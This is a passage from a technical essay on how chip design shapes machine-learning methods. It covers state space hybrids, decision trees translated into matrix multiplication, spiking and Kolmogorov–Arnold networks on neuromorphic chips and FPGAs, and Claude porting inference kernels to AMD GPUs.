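The last column shows the main weakness of a fixed-size summary. The model has to discard information before it receives the question, whereas a transformer can still access the whole text. When Lahoti and colleagues made every sixth sequence layer an attention layer, Mamba-3 scored 65.9% on the document test, better than the pure transformer.

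The speed advantage depends heavily on the length of the text. Mamba-3 took about as long as a slightly smaller transformer to read 512 tokens and generate 512 more. With 16,384 tokens of each, the transformer took seven times as long as Mamba-3, although it was still faster at reading the prompt. In training, linear attention becomes faster than ordinary attention at about 8,000 tokens, according to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026).

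### Hybrids in deployed models

Most large models that use these layers therefore combine them with ordinary attention. These hybrids include Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, whose largest version has 397 billion weights and came out in February 2026. Three of every four sequence layers in Qwen3.5 are Gated DeltaNet. Only the other layers store data for every token, so the model needs about a quarter of the usual memory for long texts, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training such models.

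In one of the most careful comparisons with a transformer, Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid, which has 7 billion weights, on up to 6 trillion tokens, with almost the same set-up as Olmo 3, an existing transformer. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after 49% fewer tokens, and it trained at least as fast per token. It was somewhat worse at code after the main phase of training but led in every group of tests after a second phase.

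Merrill and colleagues report a gain of 14.1 points on long texts, but this includes the effect of a different technique for adapting the model to long texts. With the same technique for both models, the gain was 6 points. The comparison is also weaker evidence about pure transformers than it seems, because the hybrid replaced the three-quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers that attend only to the last 4,096 tokens.

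*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, compares three models that each have 25 billion weights and use 3 billion per token. Full attention averaged 49.9% over nine tests. A version in which three-quarters of the layers attended to only the last 128 tokens averaged 51.2%, and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8%. The hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine tests. But the 128-token version, which has no recurrent layers, gained about a third as much over full attention, so a running summary is probably not the only reason hybrids do well.

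*Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. In its small models, the advantage of DeltaNet layers over attention shrank as the layers became wider, and attention was slightly ahead at the largest width. The advantage may disappear with scale, but the far larger Olmo and Qwen models still show one.

Researchers also disagree about how much attention a hybrid needs. *What Broke & Why* says that three recurrent layers to one attention layer is the best balance and that seven to one loses recall. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) found that seven to one worked well with large training budgets and used it in a released model.

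The new layers did need new software. *What Broke & Why* reports that the kernel for Gated DeltaNet caused one of its training runs to crash, and remarks that "the design that makes inference cheap is the one that made training hard". The Qwen team wrote its own kernels, which are two to three times as fast as the standard Triton ones in the forward pass and about twice as fast in the backward pass.

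Once the model was popular, other companies worked on it too. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* (2026) reports that software changes raised the model's output per AMD GPU by a factor of 4 to 19 in 13 weeks, depending on how quickly each user had to receive text. The factor of 19 exaggerates the improvement, since it comes from a speed that the old software could barely reach. The listed changes affect how the model chooses experts, how numbers are rescaled and how work is divided among GPUs. None involves the unusual Gated DeltaNet layers, so those layers were apparently not the main thing slowing the model down.

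Developers may not have to train a hybrid from scratch. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) converted two trained transformers, with about 4 and 7 billion weights, into hybrids with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. The hybrids used about a quarter of the originals' memory on texts of 128,000 tokens and could serve about twice as much text. This matters for lock-in because a company that can convert its existing model risks much less by switching.

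State space models and their relatives have overcome their hardware penalty, but they did so by fitting into the current paradigm as a new architecture. Hybrid models keep the transformer's feed-forward layers and some of its attention, learn by gradient descent, and run on the same GPUs.

### A decision tree as three matrix multiplications

Decision trees are much less like neural networks than state space models are. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, and each answer determines the next question. Small trees are easy to read, and companies use large collections of trees for tasks such as detecting fraud. Trees run well on CPUs but poorly on GPUs, because a GPU works best when thousands of threads do the same thing, while a tree sends different inputs down different paths.

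*A Tensor Compiler for Unified Machine Learning Prediction Serving* (Nakandala, Saur and colleagues, 2020) presented Hummingbird, which translates trained decision trees into operations that neural network frameworks already support. One of its methods evaluates every condition in the tree at once, including those on paths the input would never take, and then works out which path the input follows.

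Take a tree that decides on loans, with amounts in thousands of dollars. It first asks whether the applicant's income is below 30. If so, it asks whether debt is below 5, and approves the loan if it is. If income is 30 or more, it asks whether savings are below 10, and refuses the loan if they are. This gives three tests and four possible endings, or leaves:

| Leaf | Income below 30? | Debt below 5? | Savings below 10? | "Yes" answers needed | Decision |
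|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | Approve |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | Refuse |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Approve |

In the table, +1 means that the path to the leaf needs a "yes", −1 that it needs a "no", and 0 that the test is not on the path. For an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 3 and savings of 20, Hummingbird does the following:

1. It multiplies the applicant's three numbers by a matrix that picks out the right number for each test. Here this simply gives (40, 3, 20).
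2. It compares these with the thresholds 30, 5 and 10. Only the debt is below its threshold, so the answers are (0, 1, 0).
3. It multiplies the answers by the grid of +1s, −1s and 0s, which gives the four leaves scores of 1, −1, 0 and 0.
4. It compares the scores with the number of "yes" answers each leaf needs: 2, 1, 1 and 0. Only leaf 4 matches.
5. It multiplies this result by a matrix that links leaves to decisions, and the loan is approved.

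An ordinary program would need two comparisons, one for income and one for savings. The translated tree needs 29 multiplications, 20 additions and 7 comparisons, or 28 times as many operations.

The waste grows quickly with tree depth. A full tree with 10 levels of tests has 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves, so step 3 alone takes about a million multiplications, while an ordinary program would make 10 comparisons. Nakandala and colleagues found that the matrix method was the best choice for trees up to about 3 levels deep on a CPU and 10 on a GPU, or when processing few inputs at a time.

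For deeper trees and large batches, Hummingbird moves all the inputs down the tree together, one level at a time. At each level it looks up each input's current test, makes the comparison and selects the next position. The work grows only with the depth, and the GPU can still apply the same operations to every input at once. But this method consists of lookups and comparisons, which matrix units cannot do.

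### Measured speeds

Nakandala and colleagues tested Hummingbird on collections of 500 trees, each up to 8 levels deep. On the largest dataset, the standard program scikit-learn took 1,320 seconds to run one type of collection on six CPU cores. Hummingbird took 1,217 seconds on the same CPU and 5.2 seconds on an Nvidia P100 GPU. For another type, Hummingbird took 4.8 seconds on the GPU, compared with 5.6 for Nvidia's own hand-written tree software, but Nvidia's software was about 50% faster on very large batches.

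Cost is a more informative comparison, because six CPU cores are not a fair match for a data-centre GPU. In one comparison based on cloud prices, a prediction from scikit-learn on a CPU cost 10 to 120 times as much as one from Hummingbird on a GPU. The P100 has no matrix units, so these gains came from parallel arithmetic and from earlier work by others on neural network software. Newer GPUs would presumably favour the matrix method more, but their shortest number formats could cause errors. For example, rounding an income of 29.9 to 30 changes the answer to a test of whether it is below 30.

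The results were much less impressive on a broader sample. Nakandala and colleagues translated 2,317 complete prediction programs, many of which did little work on small datasets. About 60% ran faster on a CPU after translation. The effect ranged from a 1,200-fold speedup to a 60-fold slowdown. Even on a GPU, 27% of the translated programs were slower than the originals on a CPU. Programs whose data was mostly zeros did badly because the frameworks had poor support for sparse data.

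Hummingbird also translates only trained models. Training a decision tree means searching for the best question at each node, and that search still runs on the old software. The block algorithm, by contrast, gave state space models fast kernels for training, where they needed them most.

### When a translation is cheap

The two cases differ mainly in how much extra work the translation creates. Mamba-2's block method does about 1.6 times as many operations as the step-by-step method, but the matrix units of an H100 are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip, which more than makes up for the extra work. Rewriting a full 10-level decision tree as matrix multiplication increases the number of operations roughly 100,000 times, which is more than the speed of any matrix unit can make up for.

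Much of this difference comes from branches that depend on the data. A state space model does the same calculation for every token, and only the input numbers change. A decision tree saves work by skipping most of its questions, and the matrix method gives up this saving. The same would happen to a search program that abandons bad options early, or to any method whose main advantage is doing very little work per input.

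Matrix multiplication also needs full grids of the same size, so Hummingbird pads smaller trees with zeros to match the largest in the collection. Mamba-2's shared fading rate created similar regularity by letting one table describe the fading for a large part of the state.

Finally, the steps must be able to run in parallel. Researchers could split Mamba's update into chunks because it uses only multiplication and addition. Older recurrent networks also apply a nonlinear function at each step, and there is no known way to regroup those steps without changing what the network computes, so GPUs could not run them in parallel. State space models are in a sense recurrent networks with that function removed.

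It is hard to know in advance which methods can be rewritten efficiently as matrix multiplication. For three years, DeltaNet seemed not to be one of them. A method with many branches may also have a close variant with few branches that works well enough, much as Mamba-2 is a close variant of Mamba. But searching for variants that can be rewritten this way favours methods that resemble neural networks, and could easily miss a better method that does not.

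The verified programs that Tegmark and Omohundro hope for are likely to be among the harder ones to translate, since ordinary code is full of branches. Translation can also change a program's answers slightly. In half of Hummingbird's 18 main tests, some results differed from the original by more than a tiny tolerance, and in the worst test 0.8% did. This hardly matters for most predictions, but a proof about the original program would not automatically apply to the translated one.

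## Spiking and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks on chips that suit them

A method that runs badly on GPUs may do much better on another kind of chip. Spiking networks and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are useful examples because chips that suit them already exist. If such a method does worse than ordinary neural networks on a GPU but better than them on its own chip, hardware explains part of its poor reputation, as stated in step 2 of the argument. If it does worse even on its own chip, the method has other weaknesses. A complete test measures both methods on both chips, and few studies make all four measurements.

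### How a spiking network computes

Neurons in the brain communicate mostly through brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and a spiking network imitates this. In a common version, each neuron keeps a running total of its input, called its potential:

vₜ₊₁ = λvₜ − Vsₜ + xₜ₊₁

sₜ = 1 if vₜ ≥ V, and 0 otherwise

Here v is the potential, x the new input and V the threshold. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old potential that remains at each step. When the potential reaches the threshold, the neuron fires (s = 1) and its potential drops. With λ = 0.5, a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.6 at every step, the potential rises from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05. The neuron then fires, and one step later the potential is 0.125.

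In event-driven computation, a neuron that does not fire sends nothing, so it triggers no computation in the neurons it connects to. A spike is always a 1, so the receiving neuron adds the connection's weight to its potential without multiplying. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons connects to the same 1,000 others, and 5% of them fire. An event-driven chip does 50,000 additions. Dense matrix multiplication would take a million multiplications and a million additions, 40 times as many operations.

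A GPU can use very little of this advantage. Its matrix units multiply whole blocks of numbers, zeros included, so a kernel can skip a block only if every neuron in it is silent. If 5% of neurons fire at random, a group of 16 is completely silent 44% of the time, and a group of 64 only 4%. Batching makes this worse, because the same neurons would have to be silent for every input in the batch. A GPU also cannot process all the time steps in parallel, because the threshold is a nonlinear function applied at every step. Older recurrent networks had the same problem.

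*SymbolicLight V1* (2026) comes fairly close to a complete test. It compares a spiking language model with a version of GPT-2, a transformer, on a GPU and an ordinary CPU. On the GPU, GPT-2 generated text 4.0 times as fast as the spiking model. Moving from the CPU to the GPU made GPT-2 3.7 times as fast but the spiking model only 1.15 times as fast, so on the CPU GPT-2 was only about 1.2 times as fast as the spiking model. Most of the spiking model's disadvantage therefore came from the GPU and its software. But the spiking model was slower on both chips, and neither chip is designed for spikes.

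### Chips with memory beside the computation

Neuromorphic chips borrow features of the brain's layout. Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 cores, each with its own memory and up to 8,192 neurons. The weights stay in the core that uses them, and only non-zero messages travel between cores. SpiNNaker 2 has 152 small processors with 128 kilobytes of memory each, according to *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023). These are general-purpose Arm processors, so researchers can program almost any kind of neuron. The chip also has circuits for the multiplications and additions used in ordinary deep learning, so designers have started to adapt even brain-inspired chips to the dominant paradigm.

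Since moving data from separate memory takes far more energy than arithmetic, this layout suits methods that use each number only once or twice. It also suits a language model that serves one user at a time, because a GPU would have to read every weight from memory for each new token. The main drawback is limited capacity. SpiNNaker 2 has 19 megabytes of memory beside its processors, so a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights would need about 370 chips to avoid using slower external memory.

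*The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) reports that a small language model used 65 millijoules per input, 18 times less than on a GPU. The model's neurons send a message only when their value crosses a threshold. However, this result is for one input at a time. In an earlier test of a similar network that recognised gestures (*SpiNNaker2*, 2024), the energy per input did not fall with larger batches, whereas on a GPU it usually does. The advantage is therefore likely to be much smaller in a data centre than in a device with a single user.

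The result can also depend on whether one counts the energy used to exchange data with the chip. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), SpiNNaker 2 computed faster and with less energy than two CPU systems and a GPU, but data exchange took 10 to 100 times as much energy as on the other systems. The GPU was also a weak baseline for such a small network, since it used 15 to 18 joules while the CPUs used 2.1 to 2.6.

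### A language model on Loihi 2

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language model with 370 million weights to the Loihi 2 chip. The model does no ordinary matrix multiplication. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, apart from a shared scale, so the chip only has to subtract, skip or add each input. The model replaces attention with a recurrent layer that mixes each number in its state with a new value, much like the simplest state space model. Its neurons exchange numbers with many possible values, so it is not strictly a spiking network, but it suits the same hardware.

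Porting the model to Loihi 2 took a good deal of work. The chip calculates with integers, so the team had to replace the S-shaped function in the recurrent layer with straight lines between eight stored values. Each neuron can access only its own state, so rescaling a layer's outputs required extra neurons to collect a sum from all the others. The integer version was as accurate as the original in a GPU simulation. The team then put each of the model's 24 blocks on its own chip.

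Abreu and colleagues compared this system with an H100 and with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU system for robots and other devices. The generation figures are for texts of 500 tokens and the prompt figures for 16,000 tokens:

| Model | Hardware | Tokens generated per second | Joules per generated token | Millijoules per prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without matrix multiplication, 370 million weights | 24 Loihi 2 chips | 41.5 | 0.41 | 3.7 |
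| Same model | H100 | 13.4 | 10.1 | 0.9 |
| Transformer, 370 million weights | H100 | 22.4 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Llama-style transformer, 400 million weights | Jetson | 14.3 | 0.72 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 500 million weights | Jetson | 13.4 | 0.79 | 5.3 |

On the H100, the transformer generated text faster than the new model, while on Loihi 2 the new model was faster than any model on either GPU. Nobody ran a transformer on Loihi 2, so these results don't show whether the ranking changes with the chip. Abreu and colleagues also could not run their own model on the Jetson, which did not support Triton, the language of the model's GPU kernels.

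The GPU speeds are also suspiciously low. Generating each token requires reading all the model's weights once. At two bytes per weight, an H100 could do this about 4,500 times per second for the 370-million-weight transformer, but it generated only 22 tokens per second. The Jetson's memory should allow about 85 tokens per second for the 400-million-weight model, twice the speed of Loihi 2, but it generated 14. These limits count only the time spent reading weights, so real programs fall short of them, but rarely by a factor of 200. Most of the H100's time probably went into software overhead, as with the early capsule networks.

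The result reversed when the GPU had plenty of parallel work, even though the new model was designed to avoid the matrix multiplication that the GPU was designed for. The H100 processed a 16,000-token prompt with the new model at 84,600 tokens per second, compared with 6,632 on Loihi 2, and used a quarter of the energy per token.

The Loihi 2 measurements are preliminary in other ways. They leave out the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back, and the final layer would need about seven more chips. Abreu and colleagues first estimated from a single chip that generating a token would take 0.06 joules. The 24-chip system used seven times as much, which is a good reason to be careful with energy estimates for unbuilt systems.

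No chip can improve the model's accuracy, which averaged 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests where guessing would score about 33%. A comparable transformer averaged 41.1%, and the somewhat larger Qwen model averaged 51.1%. Abreu and colleagues attribute most of Qwen's lead to better training, which seems reasonable, but the comparable transformer also outscored their model.

A newer paper, *SymbolicLight V2* (2026), has a stronger baseline. It compares the same trained model on an RTX 5090, a recent Nvidia gaming GPU, and on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture. The FPGA generated 643 tokens per second to the GPU's 407 and used about one-ninth as much energy. But the GPU did 32-bit arithmetic while the FPGA used integers, and lower precision could have reduced the GPU's energy use. The two devices' power sensors also may not give comparable readings. Again, the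 devices served one user at a time, and the test did not include a transformer.

### SpikingBrain

The largest spiking language models come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents two, with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. The team started from Qwen2.5, an existing transformer, and replaced most of its attention with linear attention and attention to nearby tokens. They then trained the result on about 150 billion more tokens, compared with the 18 trillion used to train the original.

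SpikingBrain turns the inputs of its weight matrices into spikes in two steps:

1. The model divides each number by a threshold and rounds the result to get a spike count. The threshold is the average size of the numbers, divided by 3. For the inputs 0.2, −0.4, 1.8 and 0, the average size is 0.6 and the threshold 0.2, so the counts are 1, −2, 9 and 0.
2. A neuromorphic chip would write each count in binary and send one spike for each 1. Nine is 1001 in binary, so it takes two spikes, and the chip adds the weight once at its normal value and once at eight times that value. The count of 0 takes no spikes.

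A GPU skips the second step and multiplies by the whole counts, so no spikes occur. Spike coding therefore added no speed in the team's GPU tests. In a smaller model with 1.7 billion weights, the new attention layers cut the time to read 128,000 tokens from 12.6 to 4.7 seconds, and adding spike coding did not reduce it further. The 7-billion-weight model's best-known result, a speedup of more than 100 times on prompts of 4 million tokens, also comes from the attention layers. This figure is partly extrapolated, because the team could not run the original transformer on prompts that long.

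The spikes are supposed to reduce energy use on a chip that does not yet exist. The average input takes 1.13 spikes, which Pan and colleagues calculate would use 85% less energy than ordinary 8-bit multiplication and addition. They acknowledge that the estimate rests on "idealized assumptions". It covers only the arithmetic. Because only 18.4% of the inputs produce no spikes, the chip would still have to fetch more than four-fifths of the weights, which could easily take more energy than the spikes save on arithmetic.

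In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) simulated a circuit for a newer model with 5 billion weights. It used 71% less area than a circuit for ordinary 8-bit matrix multiplication and drew 47% less power at the same clock speed. These figures don't account for how much work each circuit completes. The spiking circuit spreads each number over up to seven steps, and if the ordinary circuit needs only one, the spiking circuit would use more energy for the same work.

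The converted networks are decent language models but somewhat worse than their originals. On the MMLU knowledge test, the 7-billion-weight SpikingBrain scored 65.8% before spike coding, while Qwen2.5 scored 74.2%. The 76-billion-weight version reached 73.6%, though it uses 12 billion weights per token while Qwen2.5 uses 7 billion. Spike coding then lowered the scores of both SpikingBrain models by one to two points on average across several tests.

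Other spiking language models are much smaller. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) describes one with 1.3 billion weights that learned from an ordinary model's outputs on up to 25 billion tokens. The largest in *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) has 1 billion weights and trained on at most 0.5 billion tokens. Both improved with more training, but they are far too small to show whether spiking networks would perform as well as transformers at full scale.

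### Why training still happens on GPUs

Researchers usually train a spiking network on GPUs and then copy the weights to a neuromorphic chip. Training needs much more memory than running the finished model because it stores intermediate results until backpropagation uses them. It also changes each weight by amounts that are mostly too small to represent with 8-bit weights like those on Loihi 2.

Spiking networks are also harder to train on any hardware, because a small change to a weight usually does not change whether a neuron fires, so gradient descent has no direction in which to adjust it. SpikingBrain's training avoids this by ignoring the rounding during backpropagation. Such approximations work, but ordinary networks do not need them.

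Some spiking networks are trained without GPUs. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) describes training on the chip itself with a method that passes errors back only in connection with spikes. According to *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, such training is difficult or impossible on other neuromorphic systems with less flexible digital cores. These experiments are far smaller than training a language model.

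A chip that only runs trained models is little help to a researcher who wants to try a new kind of spiking network, because the network must first be trained on other hardware. That hardware saves no work when neurons are silent, so researchers change the network to suit it. Pan and colleagues write that conventional spiking neurons are "poorly suited to large-scale training". The SpikingBrain models have no leak (λ), and training collapses all the time steps into one. The result is close to rounding numbers to 8-bit integers, which GPUs already do well. The team also made a version of SpikingBrain2.0 for Nvidia's 8-bit matrix units, because neuromorphic hardware is "not yet widely available".

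This is better evidence for step 2 than the speed comparisons. Spiking networks whose neurons change over time in complicated ways may have the most to gain from neuromorphic chips, and they are also the hardest to train on GPUs. They may well be worse than transformers at the size of current language models, but nobody knows, because the spiking models that researchers have scaled up leave out most of what made spiking networks different.

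### Curves instead of weights

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, replaces the weight on each connection with a learned curve. Each neuron only adds up the results, without applying a fixed function to the sum:

yⱼ = φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + … + φⱼₙ(xₙ)

Each φ is a function of one variable. It is made from a row of overlapping bumps, called B-splines, and training sets the height of each bump. The name comes from Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold's theorem that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from addition and functions of one variable.

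For example, a KAN can multiply x and y with two layers. The first uses straight lines to compute u = x + y and v = x − y. The second uses the curves u²/4 and −v²/4 and adds the results. For 3 and 5, u is 8 and v is −2, so the output is 16 − 1 = 15. Someone who plotted the six curves could recognise four straight lines and two parabolas and work out that the network multiplies.

KANs are said to be easier to interpret because each of their curves is easy to plot. Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues introduced the current version in 2024 and proposed that scientists could remove unimportant curves and replace the rest with familiar formulas. The claim is convincing for networks with a few dozen curves, but much less so for larger ones, because a person cannot make sense of tens of thousands of curves even if each one is easy to plot.

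The 2024 paper also reported that KANs usually trained about 10 times more slowly than ordinary networks with the same number of learned values. Every connection in a KAN has its own function, a design that runs inefficiently on GPUs. Liu and colleagues considered the slow training mainly an engineering problem and had not tried hard to make the software fast.

They were probably right, because a KAN layer can also be written as matrix multiplication. The value of each bump depends only on the input, so the GPU can compute all the bumps once and then multiply them by a matrix of learned heights. With eight bumps per curve, the matrix is eight times as large as in an ordinary layer with the same connections, but it holds proportionally more learned values. If the curves are cubic, at most four of the bumps are non-zero for any input, so some of the work is wasted, though far less than with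 a deep decision tree.

### KANs as lookup tables

An FPGA contains many small lookup tables, each storing an output for every combination of a few input bits. Users configure the tables and the wiring between them. Most FPGAs also have multipliers and blocks of memory, but far fewer of these than lookup tables.

The first attempt to put a KAN on an FPGA calculated the curves as they were needed and used so many circuits that its developers concluded KANs were impractical there. Hoang, Gupta and Harris (2025), in *KANELÉ*, replaced this calculation with lookup tables. They trained the network to work with inputs of only a few bits. A 6-bit input has only 64 possible values, so a table with 64 entries can replace a curve of any shape. The FPGA looks up the results and adds them, without multiplying. Removing an unimportant curve removes one term from the sum and frees its circuits.

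On a task of classifying dried beans, the earlier design took 18,960 nanoseconds and used about 1.7 million lookup tables. KANELÉ took 7.1 nanoseconds and used 402 lookup tables, with the same 92% accuracy. The headline speedup of up to 2,700 times comes from this comparison, but the earlier design was very inefficient. Another design for KAN-like networks had already cut the time to 130 nanoseconds.

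Comparisons with other methods on FPGAs are more informative. One task is to identify the particles that produced a spray of debris in a collider, and the other is to read the MNIST digits:

| Task | Design | Accuracy | Lookup tables | Time (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | KANELÉ | 76.0% | 1,232 | 7.1 |
| Particles | NeuraLUT-Assemble | 76.0% | 1,780 | 2.1 |
| Particles | hls4ml | 76.2% | 63,251 | 45 |
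| Digits | KANELÉ | 96.3% | 3,809 | 9.3 |
| Digits | NeuraLUT-Assemble | 97.9% | 5,070 | 2.1 |
| Digits | TreeLUT | 96.6% | 4,478 | 2.5 |
| Digits | hls4ml | 95.0% | 260,092 | 190 |

The program hls4ml translates fairly ordinary neural networks into circuits, and KANELÉ easily beats it. But NeuraLUT-Assemble, which packs small neural networks into lookup tables, is at least as accurate as KANELÉ and three to four times as fast, though it needs more tables. On a harder version of the particle task, Hoang and colleagues report an accuracy of 75.1% for KANELÉ. Another design, NeuraLUT, matches this but needs 18 times as many tables. NeuraLUT-Assemble scored 75.0% and was again faster, but KANELÉ used 41% fewer tables. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from designing a network for lookup tables, which can benefit neural networks as much as KANs.

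TreeLUT runs decision trees on an FPGA, where they classify digits slightly more accurately than KANs and almost four times as fast. Decision trees are inefficient when translated into matrix multiplication, so how well they compare with other methods also depends heavily on the chip.

Hoang and colleagues also found that, before any rounding, KANs were more accurate on most tasks than ordinary networks with the same layers, for example 97.9% against 96.7% on digits. However, that KAN was a much larger model, with 34 learned values per connection instead of one. The fairest result in KANs' favour was on a simulated running robot, where a KAN with 1,020 learned values scored an average of 2,762 after rounding to 8 bits, compared with 1,559 for an ordinary 8-bit network with 5,383 learned values.

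None of these tests includes a GPU. A GPU would be much slower, even running an ordinary network, because launching a kernel alone takes several thousand nanoseconds. Circuits this fast are useful in particle physics, where detectors produce more data than anyone can store, and in some control systems. They matter little for the tasks where large neural networks dominate.

KANELÉ's approach also does not extend to large models. The robot's network used 1,136 lookup tables for 102 connections, or about 11 each. The FPGA used for the digits and particle tasks has about 1.2 million lookup tables, so at that rate it could hold roughly 100,000 connections. Even the digit network, which started with about 49,000 connections, needed so much pruning and rounding that its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.3%. *Lossless Compression of Lookup Tables for Hardware Applications* (2026) describes a way to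 shrink KANELÉ's tables, but a language model has billions of connections.

A larger KAN would have to keep its tables in separate memory and fetch them from there. With 6-bit inputs, each connection would have a table of 64 entries, where an ordinary network has a single weight. The chip could fetch only the entry it needs, but different inputs need different entries, so a batch of inputs could not share one fetch as it shares a weight. This would lose the data reuse that makes matrix multiplication efficient. A large KAN would probably run better as matrix multiplication on a GPU, which gives it no advantage over an ordinary network.

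## Running Claude on AMD chips

A transformer stays the same when it is moved from Nvidia's GPUs to AMD's, so any difficulty in moving it comes from the chips and their software. In 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude do much of this work. This is the clearest case so far of AI lowering a software barrier, but the result was narrower than most headlines suggested.

### A weekend in July and a footnote in November

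When Anthropic was deciding whether to buy AMD hardware, one engineer connected Claude to a rack of AMD's MI355X GPUs, told it to get the machine running and left for the weekend, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026). Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, described this at an AMD event in San Francisco in July 2026. He said that a graph of the performance of Anthropic's leading model was "just going up and up and up over the weekend". AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that AMD had offered engineering help and Anthropic had declined it. Reports of the talk include no speeds, so they don't show how close the performance came to the chip's limit.

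More detail came in November, in material that Anthropic showed to investors before its stock market listing. According to the fullest account, *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 快科技, Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to get prompt processing for one of Anthropic's internal models running at a usable speed on the MI355X. The material gave 6 to 12 months as the time for the traditional approach. The model ported or wrote nearly all the kernels, with little human help. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (Downing, 2026), in Tom's Hardware, reports the same figures. The July and November accounts may well describe the same work, though none of these reports states this.

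A footnote in the material limits the result to prompt processing for a single model, so it does not cover training, the whole process of serving a model to users, or every optimisation. Prompt processing is the part of serving that suits GPUs best. Generating text depends much more on memory bandwidth, and training needs a second set of kernels.

6 to 12 months is 60 to 120 times as long as three days, but the comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same work. 快科技 describes the usual effort as dozens of engineers spending months on a new chip platform, which sounds like a bigger job than processing prompts for one model. It is also unclear how many kernels Claude wrote from scratch. AMD has tools that translate CUDA code automatically, so some kernels may have needed little more than translation and tuning.

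Both companies benefit from the story. The day before Brown's talk, AMD announced that Anthropic would install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's newer MI450-series GPUs, starting in the first half of 2027. (A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 gigawatt.) AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and to have its engineers use Claude widely. The two companies will also use Claude to speed up development of ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA.

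The order is better evidence than the anecdote, since Anthropic probably wouldn't buy so many chips if it expected serious trouble programming them. But AMD is also giving its largest customers strong financial reasons to switch. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, written for SemiAnalysis, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) calculate that OpenAI and Meta could eventually receive AMD shares worth about 105% of what they pay for AMD's racks, if they buy enough racks and AMD's share price reaches $600. This fits Liebowitz and Margolis's objection to lock-in, because AMD stands to gain from the switch and is paying customers to make it.

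### The state of AMD's kernels in 2025

The MI355X's specifications already matched those of Nvidia's B200. Its peak speed for 16-bit numbers is 2.5 petaFLOPS, against the B200's 2.2. Both have a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, and the MI355X has 288 gigabytes of memory to the B200's 180. *HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, November 2025) measured how much of this performance AMD's software could use. The team, mainly from Stanford and AMD, tested the kind of attention used in Meta's Llama models, in which several sets of queries share the same keys and values. In the backward pass of training, AMD's own kernel library reached 30% of the best known speed and PyTorch reached 24%.

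A handful of experts wrote AMD's fastest kernels in assembly, one machine instruction at a time, which was too slow to cover more than the most popular operations. They used assembly partly because of AMD's compiler. The chip's matrix units can read from all of its registers, the small memories closest to the arithmetic circuits, but in some kernels the compiler limited them to half and added instructions to copy data out of the rest. When Hu and colleagues bypassed the compiler, one attention kernel sped up from 855 to 1,024 trillion operations per second, about as fast as AMD's assembly version. They also had to write a program to find the order in which threads access a core's fast memory, because AMD had not documented it.

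Copying Nvidia's style of kernel also reduced performance. On Nvidia's chips, the best kernels assign some groups of threads to fetch data and others to calculate, and the fetching groups hand over the registers they do not need. AMD's chips divide the registers equally in advance, so the fetching groups waste their share and the calculating groups have to work on smaller tiles. A matrix multiplication kernel in Nvidia's style reached at most 1,278 trillion operations per second on the MI355X. A kernel in which every group both fetches and calculates reached 1,610 trillion, slightly more than the 1,570 trillion that Nvidia's library reached on a B200. But that was 64% of the MI355X's peak, while Nvidia's library reached 71% of the B200's.

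Writing a kernel as operations on tiles worked on both AMD and Nvidia chips. Hu and colleagues kept the programming interface from their earlier Nvidia tools and changed only the code beneath it. They also wrote that AI models of the time had trouble using new hardware features when writing kernels. Less than a year later, Claude was porting nearly all the kernels that process prompts for a leading model. This is probably partly because the models improved quickly and partly because prompt processing needed few of the difficult features.

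### Training recommendation models at Meta

The best evidence on training comes from Meta. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers from Meta and AMD adapted the models that choose posts and adverts for Meta's users. They moved the training to the MI350X, a slightly slower, air-cooled version of the MI355X. Across ten models in regular use, the AMD chips trained 1.2% faster on average than the same number of B200s. The results ranged from 18% slower to 30% faster.

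This average makes AMD's chips look slightly better than they are, because Meta lets the MI350X use 1,000 watts but limits its B200s to 750, instead of the usual 1,000, so that it can cool them with air. But Meta cares more about cost than speed per watt, and it says the AMD chips are cheaper overall.

AI agents did part of the porting. They compiled the translated CUDA code, read the error messages and revised the code until it built. They wrote substitutes for libraries that AMD lacked. They also tuned dozens of kernels, succeeding more than 80% of the time and cutting development time roughly tenfold.

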